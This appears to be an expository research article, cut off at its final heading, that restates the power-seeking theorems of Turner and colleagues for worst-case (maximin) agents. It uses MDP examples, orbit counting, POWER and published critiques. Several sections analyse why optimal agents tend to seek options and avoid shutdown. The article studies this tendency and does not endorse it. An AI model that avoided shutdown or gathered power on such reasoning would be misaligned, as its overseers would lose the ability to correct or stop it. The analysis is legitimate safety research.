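# Restating power-seeking theorems for agents that maximize their worst case

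## What the original theorems prove and where they take an average

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about sequential decision-making by an agent that pursues a goal as well as its surroundings allow. In environments with a certain kind of symmetry, most of the goals such an agent could have make it optimal to move towards states from which many different futures remain within reach. The theorems grew out of a dispute over whether highly capable artificial agents would gather resources and resist shutdown almost regardless of their goals. Some researchers expected this, while others replied that they were reading human instincts into machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that the tendency to keep many futures within reach follows from the layout of many environments and does not require human-like instincts.

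The agent in these theorems knows its goal and maximizes it. Decision theorists also study a more cautious agent, which cannot assign probabilities to the possibilities and so picks the course of action whose worst result is best. The original proofs do not show whether this agent also keeps its options open, because they average and count over many goals, while the cautious agent chooses by the worst case. Restating the theorems for the cautious agent requires knowing exactly what they prove and which steps take an average.

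### The model and an example

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. A process has a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probabilities of the next state based on the current state and action alone. A reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is for the agent to be there. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it is mixed if it uses chance. They consider only policies without chance, which is enough because every reward function has an optimal policy of that kind.

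An environment with five states is enough to show the effect. From the start, the agent can go left to state a, where it stays permanently, or right to a junction. From the junction, it moves to b or c and stays there permanently. Every move is deterministic.

The agent compares policies by adding up the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting less. It multiplies the reward after t steps by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step therefore adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

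In their proofs, Turner and colleagues represent each policy by its visit distribution, a list of the expected number of visits to each state, discounted in the same way as the rewards. In the example, going left produces one visit to the start and γ/(1 − γ) discounted visits to a. Going right and then to b produces one visit to the start, γ visits to the junction and γ²/(1 − γ) visits to b. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward. Choosing a policy is in effect choosing one of these lists, and the set of available lists depends only on the environment.

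As γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to where it ends up and less to the rewards along the way. At γ = 1 it maximizes its average reward per step. That average depends only on its long-run outcome, which is a state or pattern of states in which it can remain for good. (Turner and colleagues represent these outcomes as recurrent state distributions, which list the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run.) In the example, the long-run outcomes are a, b and c. The agent can reach two of them from the junction and only one from a, so the junction is the option-rich state of the two.

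### Counting reward functions

Suppose the three outcomes have rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent maximizes its average reward. There are six possible orders.

| Reward at a | Reward at b | Reward at c | Best reward on the right | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | right |
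| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | right |

Right is optimal in four of the six cases. Any three distinct rewards give the same split, because the highest reward is on a in two of the six orders.

Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of all versions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. Strictly, the permutations range over every state, so with five distinct rewards the orbit in the example has 120 members, of which 80 favor right and 40 favor left. The proportion is unchanged because the rewards at the start and the junction don't affect a long-run average. They do matter when γ is below 1. If every state gives a reward of 1 except the junction, which gives 0, going left is strictly better because the agent avoids a step with no reward. The example therefore compares first moves at γ = 1.

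"Most" has a precise and rather weak meaning in the theorems. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds strictly for at least as many members as the reverse inequality does. Ties count for neither side, and an even split is enough. The definition is strong in that it covers every orbit, so even when an unusual reward function reverses the inequality, at least as many of its permuted versions strictly satisfy it as reverse it.

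### POWER

Apart from the question which action is optimal, Turner and colleagues ask how much a state enables an agent to do. Their measure, which they write POWER in capitals, is the optimal value attainable from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. Two corrections make it well behaved. It leaves out the reward for the state in which the agent already is, over which it has no control, and it rescales the total so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

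POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the mean, over reward functions r, of (V*(s) − r(s)),

where V*(s) is the value, under r, of the best policy from state s.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in a has no choice and receives the reward of a forever, so the POWER of a is the mean of a single draw, 1/2. An agent at the junction goes to whichever of b and c has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws falls below x with probability x², so its mean, which is the junction's POWER, is 2/3. Discounting cancels out of both calculations, so these figures hold for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Going right seeks POWER relative to going left, meaning that it leads to a state with higher POWER.

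However, the ranking depends on the distribution. If a is certain to have reward 1 and the other states' rewards are still drawn uniformly, a has POWER 1 and the junction still has 2/3. Turner and colleagues handle this as before, by permuting. The orbit of this distribution has five members, one for each state that might have the certain reward. If b or c has it, the junction has POWER 1 and a has 1/2. If the start or the junction has it, the junction has 2/3 and a has 1/2. The junction therefore has more POWER than a in four of the five cases.

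### The two results

Both main results rest on comparing sets of options. A set B "contains a copy" of a set A if some relabeling of the states turns every member of A into a member of B. The relabeling has to be an involution, meaning it swaps states in pairs or leaves them where they are. In the example, swapping a with b turns the only outcome on the left into one of the two on the right.

Proposition 6.6 of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* compares the POWER of two states, s and s′. A visit distribution is non-dominated if it is uniquely best for some reward function and discount rate. If the set of visit distributions at s contains a copy of the non-dominated ones at s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate. If s also has a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse claim fails for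 every discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The example does not quite meet this condition. An agent that starts in a stays there, while an agent that starts at the junction must leave after one step, and no relabeling of states turns one pattern of visits into the other. A more general lemma in the appendix (E.46) solves this by subtracting the initial visit before the comparison. After that subtraction and division by γ, starting in a gives 1/(1 − γ) visits to a, and starting at the junction gives 1/(1 − γ) visits to either b or c. Swapping a and b now works, and the conclusion holds at every discount rate.

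Theorem 6.13 concerns where optimal agents end up when they maximize average reward. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes available from the same state. If D contains a copy of D′, and no other potentially best outcome shares a state with any outcome in D or D′, then for most reward functions D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal outcome. Here, too, the reverse claim fails if D has a potentially best outcome outside that copy. If D′ consists of a, and D consists of b and c, there are no other outcomes, so the second condition holds trivially, and c is the outcome outside the copy.

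Turner and colleagues point out that this theorem describes where agents end up in the long run, which doesn't always determine the actions they take to get there. It does at a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of outcomes, as in the example. They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. If a terminal state represents an agent that has been switched off, that state is only one of many long-run outcomes, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid it.

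### The proof by swapping

Let A be the smaller menu and B the larger one, which contains a copy of A under the swap φ. Let best(A, r) be the highest value that A offers under reward function r, and let φr be the reward function after the swap.

1. Relabel the states in the options and in the reward function together, and every product of visits and reward stays the same. So best(A, r) equals the highest value of the copy of A under φr.
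2. The copy lies inside B, and enlarging a menu cannot lower its best value. Hence best(A, r) ≤ best(B, φr), for every r.
3. Suppose that r strictly favors A, so that best(B, r) < best(A, r). Apply step 2 to φr in place of r. Two swaps cancel, which gives best(A, φr) ≤ best(B, r).
4. Put the pieces in a row: best(A, φr) ≤ best(B, r) < best(A, r) ≤ best(B, φr). The swapped reward function strictly favors B.
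5. The swap never sends two reward functions to the same place, and it never leaves the orbit. Each member that favors A therefore has its own partner that favors B, and the members that favor B are at least as numerous.

In the table, swapping a and b sends the rewards (10, 5, 0) to (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) to (0, 10, 5). This pairs each of the two members that favor left with a different member that favors right, and leaves two members that favor right unpaired.

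The argument for POWER is the same, except that it takes the mean of each term and permutes distributions instead of reward functions. It still works because taking a mean preserves the inequalities. In Theorem 6.13, other outcomes also compete with both sets, and a swap could improve one of them. The condition that these outcomes share no states with D or D′ allows the swap to leave their values unchanged, so the copy in B of A's best option still beats everything that option beat before the swap.

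The proof needs a swap that turns every case in favor of A into a case in favor of B, and many decision rules besides maximization allow one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this fact to generalize the result to decision rules that take some parameter as input, which may be a reward function but need not be. Such a rule is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation converts every parameter setting that favors A into one that favors B. Step 5 then applies to the rule without any changes.

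They also prove that if n different permutations meet the condition and their results never coincide, then B is favored at least n times as often as A in every orbit. The example has two such permutations, swapping a with b and swapping a with c, which together account for all four rows that favor right. Extra copies therefore do guarantee a stronger tendency, a question Turner and colleagues had left open.

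The generalization covers agents that minimize reward, agents that choose better options with exponentially higher probability, and satisficers, which pick at random among the options that meet a threshold. It also covers any other rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that the larger set contains copies of the smaller and the swaps leave the menu unchanged. The tendency can be weak. For example, a satisficer that accepts any reward of at least 3 strictly favors right only in the two rows of the table where a has reward 0, and is evenly split in the other four. The claim about "most" still holds because the satisficer never favors left.

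Some rules cannot be retargeted, such as one that always goes left whatever the parameter. The same is true of a learning algorithm that never discovers the larger set of options. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method that explores too poorly to leave the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whatever rewards it is given.

### A mean and a count

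The theorems combine reward functions in two ways. POWER averages the optimal value over reward functions, so magnitudes matter. Comparisons over an orbit count each member once, however strongly it favors one side. The result about POWER uses both methods, averaging within each distribution and counting across its permuted versions. The result about optimal outcomes needs only the count when applied to single reward functions.

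A state's POWER and the probability that going there is optimal can rank actions differently. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with uniform rewards and γ = 1 in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The action leading to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. The higher-POWER state gives access to everything the other does and more, but for most reward functions the route through it is a detour. High POWER therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will seek it, so a restatement for cautious agents has to treat claims about POWER and claims about optimality probability separately.

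Every agent in the theorems knows its own reward function before it acts, so neither the mean nor the count describes uncertainty on the agent's part. The distribution belongs to an observer who does not know which agent will turn up, and the results hold even if the observer is certain. In the definition of POWER, the agent picks its best policy separately for each reward function, and the averaging comes afterwards. The junction's value is 2/3 because the agent knows the rewards of b and c when it chooses between them. If it had to commit to one before learning anything about their rewards, it would expect 1/2 from either, the same as from a, and the junction would have no advantage.

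The distinction is easy to lose because the agent's own uncertainty can also make options valuable. A comment on *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, an early post on these results, suggests that an agent with a single goal might still favor powerful states out of subjective uncertainty, as people keep money for circumstances they cannot foresee. Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, separately formalizes a related situation in which the agent does not know its objective at first. A human communicates the objective later, and until then the agent maximizes expected performance over the plausible candidates.

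The count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, but Turner and colleagues concede that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others, which may limit how much the count predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the weighting explicit. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a probability distribution that stays the same when outcomes are swapped. In the example, this turns the count into a probability of 2/3 for right, ties aside. He also proves that no measure of power that is useful for most goals in this sense can rank every pair of options. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because it would help with a goal, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would serve many of his own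 goals, but he would not rob a bank for it. The objection seems right as a criticism of the larger argument about AI. It does not affect the mathematics, but it applies equally to the restatements.

### Agents that look at the worst case

Suppose now that the agent itself is unsure, and that it has no probabilities to work with. Its ambiguity set is the collection of reward functions or environments that it treats as possible without giving them probabilities. The collection may be rectangular, meaning that what is true at one state does not limit what can be true at another, or it may tie the states together. Nature is an imagined opponent that picks the member of the set that is worst for the agent. Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst result over the ambiguity set is best. In symbols, with U for the ambiguity set and V(π, u) for the value of policy π if u is the truth,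 a maximin agent chooses π to maximize the minimum of V(π, u) over all u in U. (Other rules exist for the same predicament, among them minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from what would have been best had the truth been known.)

In the left-right example, suppose a gives a reward of 4, c gives 3, and b gives either 10 or 0. Going left guarantees 4. Going right guarantees 3 if the agent then chooses c, and 0 if it chooses b. The maximin agent therefore goes left. An agent that maximizes expected reward and considers b's two possible rewards equally likely would go right and choose b, for an expected reward of 5.

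A merely risk-averse agent might also go left, so the two attitudes are easy to confuse. For example, an agent might assign probability 1/2 to each possibility but value a reward by its square root, so that gains count for less the more it already has. Left is then worth 2 and b about 1.6. This agent uses probabilities, and its caution comes from how it values results.

A choice between two urns shows how risk aversion differs from maximin. Each urn holds 100 balls, red or black. The first has exactly 50 of each color, and the mixture in the second is unknown. A bet pays 1 if a red ball is drawn. A risk-averse agent that assigns probability 1/2 to red in the second urn is indifferent between the urns, because they offer it the same gamble. A maximin agent that regards every mixture as possible values the bet at 1/2 on the first urn and at 0 on the second, and it also prefers the first urn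 if the bet pays on black instead. No single probability can explain both preferences, because red and black would each have to be less likely than 1/2 in the second urn.

The central lemma behind the POWER results (E.24) is more general than POWER itself, because it allows any increasing function to be applied to each optimal value before averaging. A risk-averse evaluation could use a function that discounts large values, such as the square root. This changes the figures for a and the junction from 1/2 and 2/3 to 2/3 and 4/5, and the junction's is still higher. Risk aversion of this kind therefore needs no new theorem, but aversion to unknown probabilities does, because it takes a minimum over a set where the lemma takes a mean over a distribution.

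## Deciding where the worst case enters the theorem

A "worst-case version" of the power-seeking theorems can mean at least four things. The theorem could be required to hold for every reward function instead of most. The definition of POWER could use a minimum instead of a mean. The agent could be unsure of its rewards and maximize its worst case over them, or it could know its goal but be unsure of its environment and maximize its worst case over possible environments. Nobody appears to have published any of these versions, so the results below are derived from the original proofs and from work on robust decision-making, except those attributed to a named author.

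### One example, four claims

Suppose again that a, b and c have rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and that the agent maximizes its average reward. The universal version requires right to be at least as good as left in all six orders. It fails because left is better in the two orders where a has reward 10.

Worst-case power is the lowest optimal value over the ambiguity set, when the agent learns the reward function before it acts. If any of the six orders may be true, the junction has worst-case power 5, because at worst b and c hold 5 and 0, while a has worst-case power 0. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) use the most similar published measure in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*. They ask which policies an agent should learn in advance if it will later see a reward function and use the learned policy that suits it best. They score a set of policies by the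 value of its best member under the least favorable reward function. If the set contains every policy, this score is in essence worst-case power. They stress that the order of the steps matters, since the agent picks its policy after the reward function is settled. Their algorithm built diverse sets of policies, which made simulated bodies move in quite distinct ways.

A maximin agent must choose a, b or c before it knows where the 0 is. Any of them could hold it, so left and right tie if the agent cannot randomize. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a generalization of Bayesian reasoning, also uses the maximin rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that an infra-Bayesian agent averages over ordinary uncertainty but judges a policy by its worst value where it has no probabilities.

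Turner's dissertation shows how much an agent's best policy depends on when it learns its goal, in the case of an agent that averages over possible reward functions. The agent learns its true reward function with probability p at each step. Until then, its best policy maximizes a blend of average reward and POWER, with the balance set by p. Worst-case power resembles the case where the agent learns its goal immediately, and maximin resembles the case where it never does, but both use a minimum instead of a mean.

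When the goal is fixed, nature instead picks the worst environment for the agent. Suppose a, b and c are certain to give 5, 10 and 0, but something may block the way from the junction to b. Going left then guarantees 5 and going right guarantees 0, so a maximin agent goes left. *Nondeterministic case*, a passage from Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, models the general problem as alternating moves: the agent acts, nature does the most harm it can, and the agent acts again. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) call the corresponding kind of power "goal robust". An agent has it if it can still reach its actual goal when circumstances change, like a traveler who can afford a taxi if the airport bus breaks down. "Goal agnostic" power, which is closer to POWER, is relative to an observer who does not know what the agent wants.

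So the junction has more worst-case power than the alternative, but the maximin agent is indifferent between them, and the junction is worse when b may be unreachable. Proving one version of the theorem therefore does not prove the others.

### Requiring the result for every reward function

Adding options does not make the universal version true. If right led to n separate outcomes instead of two, a would still have the highest reward in one out of every n + 1 orderings. Turner and Tadepalli raise the original guarantee for avoiding a terminal state from half of every orbit to three-quarters in one environment. They also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but even exceptions that rare would refute a claim about all reward functions.

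Some later work blurs this difference. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) presents the theorem as showing that optimal policies avoid shutdown for "almost all" reward functions. That is wrong, because if shutdown is one of three long-run outcomes, like *a* in the example, a third of the reward functions in every orbit with distinct rewards favor it. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) is more careful and notes that the theorem gives no guarantee about any single optimal policy.

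The universal version does hold under an exact condition. Let O(s) be the set of long-run outcomes available from state s, where each outcome lists the share of time spent in each state. Let M(s) be the set of all mixtures of those outcomes. At γ = 1, s is at least as good as s′ for every reward function exactly when M(s) includes every outcome in O(s′).

1. Suppose the inclusion holds, and take any reward function r. The best outcome from s′ is a mixture of outcomes available from s, so its value is a weighted average of theirs. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. Some outcome available from s is therefore at least as good.
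2. Suppose instead that some outcome d′ in O(s′) lies outside M(s). Since O(s) is finite, M(s) is a closed convex set, and it has a point m that is nearest to d′.
3. Let r = d′ − m. This is a list of numbers, one for each state, and any such list is a reward function.
4. No point of M(s) is worth more than m under r. If some point d were worth more, a small step from m towards d would stay inside M(s) and come closer to d′, but m is already the nearest point.
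5. The value of d′ under r exceeds that of m by the sum of the squares of the entries of r, which is positive. So s′ is strictly better than s under r.

Steps 2 to 5 construct a separating hyperplane, a flat boundary with d′ on one side and M(s) on the other. In the example, d′ is the outcome of staying in a, and the nearest mixture available from the junction is half b and half c. The construction assigns a reward of 1 to a and −1/2 to each of b and c, so a is worth 1 and the junction is worth −1/2.

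Mixtures matter even for an agent that never randomizes. Suppose going left sent the agent to b or c on a coin flip. No deterministic policy at the junction reproduces that outcome, but it is halfway between the two outcomes available there, and choosing between b and c is never worse than leaving the choice to a coin.

In the original theorem, the richer state only has to offer a copy of the poorer state's outcomes, because the theorem compares a reward function with its permuted partners. The universal version holds the reward function fixed, so the richer state must offer the same outcomes as the poorer one. It never does at a fork whose branches lead to outcomes with no states in common. If the states in one outcome on the poorer side have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the poorer side is strictly best. These are the forks at which Turner and colleagues' result about long-run outcomes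 predicts an agent's first move.

### What discounting does

Inclusion guarantees the universal version only for an agent that does not mind delay. Suppose we add a path from the junction to a, so that going right leads to all three outcomes and going left still leads only to a. At γ = 1, going right is at least as good for every reward function. But when γ is between 0 and 1, if a gives 1 and the other states give 0, going left is worth γ/(1 − γ) and going right only γ²/(1 − γ), because the agent reaches a one step later. At γ = 0.9, these values are 9 and 8.1. The difference is γ, which is always positive in this range but becomes a smaller share of the total as γ approaches 1.

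The same problem arises whenever two moves lead with certainty to different states, x and y, and the discount factor γ is below 1. Suppose x has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0, and let V be the highest optimal value of any state. In any state other than x, an agent gets no reward now and at most γV afterwards, which is less than V. So only x has the value V, and moving to x is strictly better than moving to y, however many options y has.

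The result changes if, as in POWER, the reward of the current state does not count. From the enlarged junction, the agent can move to state a at the next step and stay there, just as it can if it starts in a. It can therefore do at least as well from the junction as from a, for every reward function and every discount rate. So the universal version can hold for what a state makes possible but fail for the choice to go there. Discounting also makes the conditions of the original results stricter. In *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, the claim about wide sets of terminal states puts no condition on the paths that lead to them, but the claim about having strictly more options also requires the paths to match.

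### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney studies the same question using decision trees. Each option gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Because agents may randomize, each set includes all mixtures of its lotteries. A probability distribution over the agent's possible goals represents ignorance of those goals. It must treat outcomes alike, rule out no goals, and give zero probability to complete indifference between outcomes. A ranking of options is *weakly* convergent if, for every such distribution, an agent drawn from it is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

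| What the richer option's set of lotteries contains | Strongest guarantee |
|---|---|
| The poorer option's lotteries, and others besides | strict |
| The poorer option's lotteries, all in its interior | absolute |
| A relabeled copy of them, and others besides | weak |
| A relabeled copy of them, all in its interior | strict |

Inclusion does not guarantee that an agent chooses the richer option, because the two options can tie. The richer option is never worse, but an agent whose favorite lottery is available under both may choose either. If the poorer option's lotteries lie in the interior of the richer option's set, the agent can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so the richer option is strictly better for every agent that is not wholly indifferent. Every such agent would also accept a small enough risk to get it. For example, choosing freely among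 a, b and c has this advantage over receiving one of them at random.

To show that a copy guarantees only the weakest form, Tarsney compares a single lottery with a choice between two others. The single lottery gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The first alternative gives them 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the second gives them 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the single lottery into the first alternative. The second alternative doesn't make an agent more likely to prefer the pair, because an agent prefers the single lottery if it likes outcome 1 better than outcome 2, and the pair if it likes outcome 2 better.

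This also seems to be a counterexample to part of Theorem 6.13 in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. If the three outcomes are terminal states, the pair contains a copy of the single lottery, and the spare is uniquely best whenever outcome 2 has a higher reward than outcome 1. The theorem as printed then implies that the reverse claim fails. But swapping outcomes 1 and 2 pairs off the members of every orbit exactly, so the split is even and the reverse claim holds. This doesn't change the main claim, that the larger set does at least as well in every orbit, or the two-to-one split in the left-right example.

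Tarsney proves that power cannot rank every pair of options when there are three or more outcomes. The proof compares a veto, which lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the others equally likely, with a boost, which lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With three outcomes, an agent that finds two of them perfect (utility 1) and one worthless (utility 0) gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 4/5 from the boost. An agent that finds only one of them perfect gets 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change these values, so the veto is better for every utility function in the first agent's orbit and the boost is better for every one in the second's, which means that which option offers more power depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

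Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion, since most actions rule out something that others allow. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, because the set of lotteries it makes available includes every other set, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

### Whether a universal version answers the counting objection

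Turner and colleagues caution that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks whose behavior the count is supposed to describe. It cannot describe a given agent's behavior, because that agent acts on its own reward function and not on permutations of it. If it describes the behavior of agents that designers might have built instead, it matters only if the designers could easily have ended up with permuted rewards, and this needs an argument.

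Thorstad's 2026 paper gives the example that he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. A permutation of his values reverses this preference, but it does not follow that he could easily have had the reversed values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the number of permutations that favor a crime, but makes him hardly any more likely to commit one.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything available elsewhere, and by the counting argument most reward functions favor entering it. Either designers can neutralize dangerous agents by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much alike and value them accordingly. In the second case, the number of states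 inside and outside Dreamland is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

A universal version of the theorem would answer the objection about weights. If one state is at least as good as another for every reward function, it is at least as good for the one the designers choose, so the theorem needs no assumption about how likely each reward function is. Dreamland poses no problem either. Adding states to it creates more copies of outcomes found elsewhere but never adds the originals, so inclusion does not hold however large Dreamland grows.

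The universal version, however, does not cover most of the disputed cases. In the model of Turner and colleagues, shutdown is a state with its own reward, and some reward functions favor it. Tarsney gets survival to include death by supposing that a surviving agent could do nothing and so obtain the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. Survival is then never worse, but the assumption excludes any agent that cares about the difference between being idle and being switched off. The remaining result is secure, but close to the truism that it never hurts to have the same options and more, provided you give up nothing to get them.

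Worst-case power and the maximin rule avoid the weights in another way, by treating all reward functions in an ambiguity set equally. A far-fetched permutation counts as much as the reward function a designer favors, and it alone can set the minimum. The results therefore depend on which reward functions the set contains, particularly on whether a low reward at one state limits how low the rewards at other states can be.

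## When each state's reward is uncertain separately

The theorems are easiest to restate when a low reward at one state doesn't restrict the rewards at other states. Suppose the agent knows only that each state's reward lies between a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s), and treats every combination of rewards within these bounds as possible. The set of these combinations is called a "rectangular" ambiguity set because it is a rectangle when there are two states and a box when there are more.

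Such sets arise when people have trouble putting exact numbers on what they want. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, simulate a user who answers yes-or-no questions about whether a reward is at least a certain number, and each answer tightens one bound. In *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2026), an adversary picks both rewards and transition probabilities from intervals.

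### Why only the lower bounds matter

A maximin agent with a rectangular set ranks policies exactly as an ordinary agent would if each state's reward were its lower bound.

1. As long as the agent knows how its actions move it between states, its discounted visits depend only on the policy. The value of the policy, which is visits times reward summed over the states, is therefore linear in the rewards, a property on which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds the whole treatment of uncertain rewards.
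2. No policy visits a state a negative number of times. Lowering a reward therefore either lowers the value of a policy or leaves it unchanged.
3. In a box, nature can lower every reward to its bound at once. The worst value of a policy is therefore its value under l.
4. The same list l is the worst case for every policy. The maximin agent compares the same numbers as an agent that is certain its reward function is l, so it makes the same choices.

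The upper bounds do not affect the worst case. The argument also works for average reward, because the share of time spent in a state cannot be negative either. Randomizing does not help, since an ordinary agent always has an optimal deterministic policy. A single policy is also optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément shows that this can fail when the rewards at different states depend on each other.

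Step 3 requires every reward to have its own interval. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers rewards that depend on actions as well as states, where the actions at a state share a budget for how far their rewards can fall. The worst rewards then depend on the policy. In one version, if the agent always takes the same action, the worst case lowers that action's reward by the full budget. If the agent tosses a fair coin between two actions, the worst case lowers each reward by only about 71% of the budget, so no single list of lower bounds describes both cases. This problem does not arise here because rewards depend only on states.

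Lowering rewards never raises the optimal value, so the lowest optimal value over the box is the one under l. Worst-case power, which allows the agent to learn the rewards before acting, therefore equals the value that a maximin agent can guarantee without learning them. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) contains a similar result for decision processes whose parameters have upper and lower bounds. Its "pessimistic optimal policy" guarantees a value equal to the lower bound on the optimal value across all processes within those bounds.

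### The theorems for permuted intervals

The maximin agent acts like an ordinary agent with reward function l, so the original theorems apply to it directly. The restated version permutes whole intervals instead of the rewards that Turner and colleagues permute, and the lower bounds move with the intervals. Boxes that differ only in their upper bounds share the same lower bounds, but every list of lower bounds in an orbit comes from the same number of boxes, so the proportions are the same as before.

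For long-run outcomes, the larger set of outcomes is then at least as likely as the smaller to contain a maximin choice, for most rectangular sets and under the conditions of the original theorem. For example, if a, b and c have lower bounds 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the agent goes right in four of the six orders, whatever the upper bounds are.

This is also a case of retargetability, with the ambiguity set as the parameter. Exchanging the intervals of a and b turns every box that strictly favors left into one that strictly favors right. Exchanging the intervals of a and c does the same, and the two exchanges never produce the same box. Turner and Tadepalli's result on multiple permutations then implies that, in every orbit, at least twice as many boxes strictly favor right as strictly favor left.

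The result about POWER also carries over. Suppose an observer does not know the agent's intervals and treats each lower bound as an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. Worst-case power then averages 1/2 at a and 2/3 at the junction, the same as the original POWER values.

So far, having agents maximize their worst case has changed the theorems very little. But these results are weaker than they look, because they can be vacuous and can suggest the opposite of what is true of actual agents.

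### An agent that knows nothing

Suppose the agent knows only that every reward lies between 0 and 1. All the lower bounds are 0, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent is indifferent between them. Permuting the intervals gives back the same box, so the orbit has just one member, and that member strictly favors neither direction. Since zero is at least as large as zero, this orbit meets the condition for "most" with right ahead of left and also with left ahead of right. The restated theorem is true of this agent but has no content. (It does have content for other rectangular sets, because unequal lower bounds produce larger orbits.)

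Worst-case power stays at 0 however many outcomes a state leads to, because the box includes the case where all their rewards are 0. If rewards are instead independent uniform draws, the best of n outcomes has a mean reward of n/(n + 1), so the state's POWER rises from 1/2 with one outcome to 10/11 with ten. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) objects to rectangular sets because they in effect assume that everything takes its worst value at the same time, which the paper says rarely happens in practice.

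An agent that averages over its uncertainty is also indifferent if it must commit before learning any rewards. But if it expects to learn them later, it has a reason to keep its options open, which Turner's model represents as the weight on POWER. The worst-case agent with a rectangular set has no such reason, because its worst-case power is 0 on both sides.

Analysts can also use a rectangular set unintentionally. The standard algorithm for robust decision processes works through the states one at a time and assumes the worst reward at each. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that if the true set is not rectangular, this algorithm finds the values for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For example, when a, b and c have rewards 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the smallest rectangular set containing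 the six possibilities also allows all three rewards to be 0. The junction's worst-case power then drops from 5 to 0, and its advantage disappears.

### Breaking the tie

An indifferent agent still has to move. If it picks one of the three outcomes at random and goes there, it goes right with probability 2/3. If it instead picks a first move or a deterministic policy at random, the probability is 1/2. Two of the four deterministic policies go left, and they differ only in what they would do at a junction they never reach.

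Turner and Tadepalli compare the first method to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. They prove that an agent that chooses uniformly among its best outcomes tends to favor the larger set. With this tie-breaking rule, the restated theorem is no longer empty for the ignorant agent, because the agent is strictly more likely to choose right than left in the only member of the orbit.

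The two methods can also give opposite results. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five actions at the start. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. A player that picks its first action at random dies with probability 4/5. A player that instead picks at random one of the screens it could reach after 1,000 steps, and then plays to reach it, will very probably leave the first room, because far more of those screens are outside it. Any preference for options under complete ignorance therefore comes from the tie-breaking rule, and some rules, such as always taking the first action on a list, produce no such preference.

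The agent's choice under complete ignorance is also sensitive to small changes in the lower bounds, so it matters where those bounds come from. If the lower bound of a rises to 0.01 while those of b and c stay at 0, the agent is certain to go left, however good b and c might turn out to be.

### When the unfamiliar outcomes are on the richer side

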